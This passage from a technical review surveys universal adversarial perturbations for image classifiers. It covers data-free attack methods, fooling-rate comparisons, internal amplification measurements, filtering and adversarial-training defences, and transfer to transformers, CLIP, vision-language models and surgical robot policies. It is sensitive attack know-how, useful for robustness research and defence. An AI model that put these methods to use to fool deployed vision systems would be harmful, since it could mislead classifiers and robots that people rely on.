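| GoogLeNet | 48.7% | 39.9% | 78.6% | 87.6% | 90.5% |
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 81.3% | 85.6% | 89.5% | 97.4% |
| VGG-19 | 75.4% | 79.5% | 80.9% | 86.8% | 96.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 49.9% | 29.9% | 62.9% | 65.4% | 90.2% |
| Mean | 67.9% | 62.1% | 79.4% | 84.1% | 94.2% |

Structure clearly matters, since the jigsaw images beat noise by 16 points on average and by almost 39 on GoogLeNet. But the jigsaw images contain no objects and are made without the network's weights, so the structure does not have to come from the network's "memory". Over these five networks (counting CaffeNet as AlexNet), performance drops by 10 points when jigsaw images replace photographs, and by 13 when class impressions replace them in the NAG generator. On ResNet-152, both drops are about 25 points. The two methods differ in other ways, but these results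 don't suggest that class-specific content gives class impressions an advantage.

In the same experiments, Zhang and colleagues fooled VGG-16 on 96.0% of images using only 64 training photographs, varied by rotating, cropping and flipping. With 32 photographs, the rate was 93.5%, still above the jigsaw result. The ratio of ten impressions to one photograph is therefore specific to NAG and ResNet-152. With a method that makes better use of photographs, it would take more than ten impressions to match one photograph.

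### Later methods and whether their rates are comparable

Liu and colleagues combined noise and jigsaw images in TRM-UAP. They found that starting with complex images made convergence difficult, so they began with simple ones and gradually increased the spread of the noise and the number of jigsaw pieces. The method also has a new loss, which accounts for part of the result. For the patterns computed on ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet, the part of the loss that shrinks negative values added roughly 8 to 18 points.

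Lee and colleagues developed their pseudo-semantic prior, which uses enlarged crops of the unfinished pattern as stand-in images, after noticing that a network might label a whole pattern "safe" but label crops from it "brain coral", "puck" or "slot". An unfinished pattern therefore supplies something like class impressions without extra work. They also rotate, rescale or shuffle the crops, which raised the fooling rate, although the same alterations lowered it when applied to plain noise.

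Lee and colleagues also list AT-UAP-U, a 2022 method from another group that uses random noise images, each altered by its own attack. These methods appear in the same table as GD-UAP.

| Method | AlexNet or CaffeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD-UAP with range prior, 2018 | 87.02% | 63.08% | 64.67% | 37.3% | 71.44% | 64.7% |
| GD-UAP, rerun in 2023 | 85.24% | 90.01% | 87.34% | 45.96% | 45.87% | 70.9% |
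| Class impressions, 2018 | 89.04% | 71.59% | 72.84% | 60.72% | 75.28% | 73.9% |
| Jigsaw images, 2021 | 91.07% | 89.48% | 86.81% | 65.35% | 87.57% | 84.1% |
| AT-UAP-U, 2022 | 96.66% | 94.50% | 92.85% | 73.15% | 82.60% | 88.0% |
| TRM-UAP, 2023 | 93.53% | 94.30% | 91.35% | 67.46% | 85.32% | 86.4% |
| Pseudo-semantic prior, 2025 | 91.77% | 96.26% | 94.65% | 85.65% | 81.43% | 90.0% |

All of these methods use a size limit of 10 and the ImageNet validation images, but their rates are not fully comparable. The first column mixes two networks, because later papers list the 2018 CaffeNet rates under AlexNet. The software and setup also differ, and the two GD-UAP rows show how much that can change the rates. Liu and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both copied the class-impression rates from the 2018 paper, so part of the apparent progress since then may come from the change of setup. Class impressions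 also lead GD-UAP by 3 points instead of 9 if the GD-UAP rerun is the reference. The comparison between TRM-UAP and the pseudo-semantic prior is safer, because the pseudo-semantic prior follows TRM-UAP's setup.

The newest method, by Lee and colleagues, is arguably not fully data-free, because they used 1,000 ImageNet training images to choose the settings for the alterations and the number of crops. They did not use those images to compute gradients, but a data-free attacker is supposed to have no access to the training set. The effect is probably small, because the results barely changed across most of the settings they tried.

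They compared their patterns with SGA-UAP, a recent data-driven method. SGA-UAP has the higher mean white-box fooling rate, 95.9% against 90.0%. But over the 20 pairs of different networks, the data-free patterns fool 70.4% of images, compared with 63.9% for SGA-UAP. In this test, real photographs therefore gave no overall advantage to an attacker who lacks the target's weights.

### Protecting photographs from editing

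In *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) also used jigsaw images, but for defense. They computed a single pattern that people could add to their photographs to stop others from altering them with AI. The pattern targets Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, which creates or edits a picture by removing noise step by step, guided by a text prompt.

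The pattern makes the model treat any photograph as a picture of something else, such as a tiger, rather than changing a label. The loss is the squared difference between the model's cross-attention outputs for the protected image and for a real target picture, both with the prompt "tiger", summed over the layers. These outputs combine the words of the prompt with parts of the image. The data-free version uses jigsaws as the protected images during optimisation, and the only other picture it requires is the target, which the diffusion model can generate.

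To test the pattern, the team edited 500 generated images and measured how similar the results were to the originals. The similarity was 0.744 without protection, 0.685 with the data-free (jigsaw) pattern and 0.673 with the full method, which used 10,000 real images with captions and a second loss. The data-free pattern therefore achieved about four fifths of the full method's reduction. Methods that compute a separate pattern for each photograph scored between 0.662 and 0.705, but they had a looser size limit of 16 and took 8 to 212 seconds per image on a graphics card. The universal pattern keeps to the limit of 10 used for the classifiers. These similarity scores cannot be compared with fooling rates, because they measure a different kind of damage to a different kind of network.

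## Measurements inside networks, defences and newer models: are the features fragile?

Mopuri and colleagues see the disturbance's growth from layer to layer as a sign that the features themselves are unstable. The fooling rate cannot test this because it measures only how often the predicted label changes, so the GD-UAP paper also includes measurements from inside VGG-16.

### How the disturbance grows in VGG-16

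For each layer *i*, Mopuri and colleagues compared the activations for a photograph *x* with and without the pattern δ:

Relative change = ‖*l*ᵢ(*x* + δ) − *l*ᵢ(*x*)‖₂ / ‖*l*ᵢ(*x*)‖₂

The relative change rose steadily with depth. The table gives its value for 1,000 validation images at the input to the last layer, which computes the class scores.

| Perturbation | Relative change at the input to the last layer | Fooling rate |
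|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.0006 | 8.62% |
| GD-UAP, pattern only | 0.867 | 45.47% |
| GD-UAP, range prior | 1.142 | 63.08% |
| GD-UAP, real training images | 3.169 | 77.77% |

The network clearly amplifies these patterns. A pattern whose entries all sit at +10 or −10 has a Euclidean length of about 3,900, or 8% of the length of an average photograph. By the last layer, the change amounts to between 87% and 317% of the original activations. Random noise nearly vanishes on the way, so VGG-16 is sensitive to particular small changes and not to small changes in general. (The figure of 0.0006 is hard to reconcile with a fooling rate of 8.62%, since so small a shift should change only labels that were almost tied.)

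The match between the shift and the fooling rate is weaker evidence. The last layer computes the scores only from these activations, so a label cannot change unless they do, whatever the cause. The three optimised patterns also share an objective that rewards high activations in every convolution layer, so some of the growth comes from the optimisation itself. It would be more informative to know whether patterns from other methods grow in the same way, and whether the growth is smaller in ResNet-152, which GD-UAP seldom fooled.

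Mopuri and colleagues also examined why a pattern that excites the network on its own should disturb its response to photographs. If *f* is the output of the last convolution layer and responses add up, then *f*(*x* + δ) should be close to *f*(*x*) + *f*(δ) for a photograph *x* and a pattern δ. The change in the photograph's features would then be as large as the response to the pattern alone. On VGG-16 the two sizes differed but were strongly correlated. They conclude that the network is not locally linear and that their method exploits the correlation.

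The correlation shows that the response to the pattern alone was a usable guide during the optimisation. But the measurements come from successive stages of one run, in which the optimisation keeps raising ‖*f*(δ)‖, so any other quantity that grows during the run will correlate with it.

The conclusion about linearity does not follow, because requiring outputs to add up is stricter than requiring local linearity. Suppose a unit subtracts 5 from its weighted sum and outputs zero if the result is negative. A photograph contributes 50 to the sum and the pattern contributes 3. Adding the pattern to the photograph raises the output from 45 to 48, as a linear approximation around the photograph predicts. But the pattern alone produces an output of zero, so the separate outputs add up to only 45. A network can therefore fail the GD-UAP test and still be linear near each photograph.

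### Singular vectors of a single layer

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, rely on local linearity. For a small pattern, the change in layer *i* is approximately *J*ᵢ(*x*)δ, where the Jacobian *J*ᵢ(*x*) is the matrix of slopes of every activation with respect to every pixel. They looked for the δ within the size limit that maximises

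Σ ‖*J*ᵢ(*x*)δ‖_q^q, summed over a batch of photographs,

usually with *q* = 10, which gives most weight to the activations that change most. The solution is a generalised singular vector of the stacked matrices, and its singular value measures how far the layer stretches it. The matrices are far too large to store, so Khrulkov and Oseledets found the vector by repeated multiplication, which needs only the product of the matrix with a given vector.

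With 64 photographs and the usual limit of 10, their best patterns fooled VGG-16 on 52% of the validation images, VGG-19 on 60% and ResNet-50 on 44%. The method is data-driven but needs few images, since 16 photographs were enough to fool VGG-19 on 56% of the validation images.

This is a narrower version of the fragility claim. In both, the network magnifies certain small changes, but here magnification at one layer is enough, and the layers that worked best were close to the input. Liu and colleagues got a similar result when they dropped the deeper layers from their data-free objective. Khrulkov and Oseledets noticed that their patterns resemble edges and suggested that the patterns disrupt edge detection in the first layers. If different networks learn similar edge detectors, this would also explain why the patterns transfer between networks. The VGG-19 pattern fooled VGG-16 on 60% of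 images and ResNet-50 on 47%, more than those networks' own patterns did.

However, the amount of stretching does not predict the fooling rate well. In VGG-19, a layer with a singular value of 3,064 gave a fooling rate of 52%, while an earlier layer with a value of 785 gave 60%. The comparison works better between networks, where ResNet-50 has the smallest values and the lowest fooling rate. A large change in the activations is evidently not enough. Its direction must matter too, but the GD-UAP measurements record only its size.

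### The pattern as a dominant feature

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) looked at direction in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*. They gave a network the photograph alone, the pattern alone and the two added together, and recorded all 1,000 class scores each time. They then correlated the scores for the combined input with the scores for the photograph and with those for the pattern. The input whose scores correlate more strongly with the combined scores contributes more to the result.

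They first checked this measure by adding pairs of ordinary photographs and giving the sums to VGG-19. In 445 of 1,000 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and the correlation identified that photograph 96% of the time.

They then added a universal pattern designed to turn every image into a "sea lion". The scores for the combined image followed the pattern's scores and had almost no correlation with the photograph's. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a universal perturbation is itself a feature and that the photograph acts as noise on top of it. With perturbations computed for a single image, the photograph's scores remained dominant even though the label changed.

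The GD-UAP patterns have no target class, and the effect was weaker for patterns of this kind. The pattern's scores still correlated more strongly with the combined scores than the photograph's did, but by a smaller margin. The main analysis also uses one photograph and one network, and a supplement covers further cases.

If the pattern only destroys the photograph's features, the network's scores for the combined image should resemble neither its scores for the photograph nor those for the pattern, and the wrong labels should be spread across many classes. If the pattern adds a feature of its own, the scores should resemble those for the pattern alone, and the wrong labels should fall mostly in a few classes.

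Several results support the idea that the patterns add a dominant feature. Lee and colleagues report that data-free patterns, like data-driven ones, tend to push images towards one dominant label. When Mopuri and colleagues added patterns from the class-impression generator to the validation images, 95% of VGG-F's predictions fell within 212 of the 1,000 labels, although the generator's training rewards variety. With the 2016 algorithm, they fell within 173. The GD-UAP measurements also support the idea in one case. The pattern computed from real images produced a relative change of 3.169 in the last layer's activations, which means that they became, on average, at least 2.169 times as long as before. This pattern therefore adds a strong signal of its own as well as disturbing the photograph's.

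Other results fit less well with the idea that photographs act as mere noise to the pattern. When Zhang and colleagues computed targeted patterns, photographs from three unrelated collections worked about as well as ImageNet photographs, but Gaussian noise and plain white images did worse. If photographs were only noise to the pattern, real noise should have been able to replace them. The "sea lion" feature is also largely specific to the network that produced it. The pattern computed for AlexNet fooled VGG-16 on 60.43% of images, but VGG-16 classified only 0.13% of them as sea lions. The target class carried over to a substantial share of images only between VGG-16 and VGG-19. Transfer to other networks must therefore come from general disruption, or from the pattern resembling some other class to those networks.

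Another explanation attributes the weakness to the training data. As *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarises it, standard training favours features that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can alter. These features are fragile in the group's sense but also useful, so a network that didn't use them might be less accurate on ordinary photographs.

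### Filtering the input

Mopuri and colleagues tested eleven defences on GoogLeNet. Ten of them alter the image or combine the predictions for several crops. The other is a perturbation rectifying network, a separate network trained to remove patterns made by the 2016 algorithm.

| Defence | Accuracy on clean images | GD-UAP, pattern only | GD-UAP, range prior | 2016 algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
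| None | 69.74% | 58.62% | 71.44% | 78.5% |
| Ten crops | 70.94% | 46.6% | 54.3% | not tested |
| Gaussian smoothing | 58.12% | 25.80% | 35.62% | 32.78% |
| Median smoothing | 51.78% | 35.08% | 46.98% | 37.02% |
| Bilateral smoothing | 60.28% | 17.06% | 21.50% | 22.74% |
| Colours reduced to 3 bits | 63.20% | 48.66% | 61.34% | 69.62% |
| Colours reduced to 2 bits | 45.50% | 46.74% | 56.76% | 65.40% |
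| JPEG, 75% quality | 67.50% | 35.66% | 51.22% | 42.62% |
| JPEG, 50% quality | 64.16% | 29.34% | 41.84% | 31.40% |
| Total variation minimisation | 50.50% | 27.9% | 31.9% | 26.22% |
| Image quilting | 51.30% | 30.76% | 36.12% | 25.84% |
| Perturbation rectifying network | 68.90% | 31.34% | 46.60% | 21.35% |

The paper states that universal perturbations still change more than 45% of labels under most of the defences. This is true of the pattern made with the range prior, which passes 45% under 6 of the 11 defences. The pattern made without the prior does so under only 3, and the 2016 algorithm's pattern under 2 of the 10 it was tested against. The range-prior pattern still withstands defences better than the 2016 pattern. Its fooling rate is 7 points lower with no defence, but higher under seven of those ten defences.

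Bilateral smoothing, which averages each pixel with neighbours of similar colour, works best. It cuts the range-prior rate from 71.44% to 21.50%, but it also lowers accuracy on clean images from 69.74% to 60.28%, a price that Mopuri and colleagues call unacceptable. JPEG compression at 50% quality costs less accuracy and leaves a fooling rate of 41.84%. Over all six ImageNet networks, bilateral smoothing lowers the mean range-prior rate from 69% to 30%. (The same comparison lists JPEG rates for VGG-19 and ResNet-152 that are identical to the undefended rates, which is probably a copying error.)

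The network recovers many labels once a filter blurs the fine detail in the pattern, so much of the damage depends on that detail. But the filters also lower accuracy on clean images, which suggests that the network is sensitive to small changes there too. The tests probably understate the threat from an attacker who knows about the filter, because the patterns seem to have been computed for the undefended network.

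### Changing the network

A more direct test of layer-by-layer amplification used a hybrid network. Its first stage is a scattering transform, a fixed calculation that cannot increase the distance between two inputs, and learned convolution layers follow. If amplification in the early layers causes the fooling, this network should be harder to fool.

The patterns fooled the hybrid network moderately less often than they fooled ordinary networks. Patterns computed for VGG-13 with the range prior fooled the hybrid on 30.96% of images and ResNet-18 on 39.14%. Patterns computed for ResNet-18 fooled the hybrid on 27.82% and VGG-13 on 44.70%. Over all the versions of GD-UAP, the hybrid's rate was about 13 points lower than that of the ordinary network. However, Mopuri and colleagues tested only transfer, because gradients through the scattering transform are hard to compute. The patterns may have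 transferred less well because the hybrid differs more from the networks they were computed for.

Adversarial training adds perturbed images to the training set and leaves the network's architecture unchanged. In *Ask, Acquire, and Attack*, Mopuri and colleagues trained a target network further on an equal mix of clean images and images carrying patterns from the class-impression generator. After two passes through the data, the generator's fooling rate fell from 75.28% to 62.51%. They then retrained the generator against the new network, and the rate rose to 68.72%. Further rounds did not make the network much more robust.

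The network had learned to resist some of the generator's patterns, but others still worked. This is evidence that the weakness covers many directions, which fits the varied patterns that the generator and the 2016 algorithm produce. It is not strong evidence that training cannot remove the weakness, because the already trained network received only two more passes of training.

The group's later work covers both attack and defence. *FDA* (2019) presents the Feature Disruptive Attack, which perturbs one image at a time and targets the internal features instead of the label. The paper reports that attacks based on class scores leave information about the clean image in the deep features, while the new attack removes it and so also disrupts captioning and style transfer. Fooling rates are therefore weaker evidence of fragile features, because a label can change while the features still describe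 the photograph. In 2020 the group worked on single-step adversarial training, which needs little computation because it computes each perturbation with one gradient step. Networks trained this way often learn to mask their gradients, which weakens the training attack but leaves the network vulnerable. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) and *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (2020) propose changes to the training procedure. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020) uses a stronger single-step attack and reports the best robustness among single-step methods at the time.

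### Transformers, image-text models and robot policies

The networks in the original experiments date from 2012 to 2015. Many newer models are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compute relations between all of them. *CaptionFool* (2026) attributes their greater robustness to their use of the whole image instead of local features. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) also notes that universal perturbations designed for convolutional networks are limited against transformers.

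Data-driven patterns still reduce accuracy considerably. In *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026) made them from ImageNet photographs with an evolutionary search, which combines and mutates candidate patterns without using gradients. Accuracy fell from 69.8% to 40.6% on GoogLeNet and from 76.1% to 30.9% on ResNet-50. The transformer ViT-B/16 lost the least, falling from 81.1% to 58.2%.

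Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies*, tested three systems that turn camera images into the movements of a surgical robot. They computed one pattern per system from its training recordings, so this attack is also data-driven. When the task was to lift a piece of foam from a soft model of tissue, with ten trials per condition, the patterns cut the success rate from 90% to 60% for one system, from 90% to 50% for another and from 70% to zero for the third, π0. Random noise lowered each rate by at most 10 points. Optimised noise can therefore do more damage than random noise in robot control as well as in image classification.

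The closest test of GD-UAP itself on newer models comes from Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*. They applied existing patterns to nine versions of CLIP, a type of model trained to match images with captions, which classifies a photograph by comparing it with the names of the classes. Seven of the nine are transformers. The GD-UAP pattern made for classifiers removed 40.7% of their accuracy on average over eight datasets, but only 24.3% on ImageNet. TRM-UAP, another data-free method, did about as well, with an average of 42.0%. Some patterns designed for CLIP did worse than either, and the best of the earlier ones reached 51.6%. (Huang and colleagues took the patterns from public repositories. GD-UAP also has a version that uses real images, so its result may not be strictly data-free.)

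The same GD-UAP patterns had little effect on four larger models that describe images or answer questions about them, lowering scores by 3.6% to 25.2%. But the new method, which uses ImageNet photographs and up to 64 CLIP models, removed 75.6% of accuracy on the nine CLIP versions and up to 67.3% of the larger models' scores. These models are therefore vulnerable to universal perturbations, even though the older patterns work poorly on them. All these tests measure transfer, so they do not show how well a data-free pattern would work if an attacker computed it from a transformer's own weights.

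The X-Transfer patterns also give some support to the idea of a dominant feature. They look like buildings mixed with scraps of text, and the shapes become clearer as the success rate rises. However, CLIP models interpret them as unrelated things such as cheese. Huang and colleagues add that adversarial training did not make models robust to other kinds of perturbation, such as those with limited Euclidean length or those confined to a patch.

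Networks with the same architecture but different training provide better evidence about the features themselves. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compares networks that learned from unlabelled images with one trained on labels. On average across several universal attacks, including data-free ones such as Fast Feature Fool, ResNet-50 lost 77% of its ImageNet accuracy when trained with a method called MoCo v1, 50% when trained on labels and 36% to 38% when trained with MoCo v3. The fragility of convolutional features therefore depends heavily on the training method.

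Transformers were not consistently better in this study. With a method called DINO, the larger transformer lost 38% and ResNet-50 lost 44%. With MoCo v3, a transformer of about the same size as ResNet-50 lost 64%, far more than ResNet-50 did.

Çağatan and colleagues then fine-tuned all the weights of the ResNet-50 networks on other image collections. The networks ranked in nearly the same order of vulnerability to universal attacks as before, with a rank correlation of 0.88 between ImageNet and the new tasks. For attacks computed separately for each image, the correlation was only 0.12. These figures are rough because there were only eight networks, but they suggest that the weakness to universal patterns lies in the features learned in the original training, as the group's claim requires. They also suggest that fine-tuning does not easily remove it.
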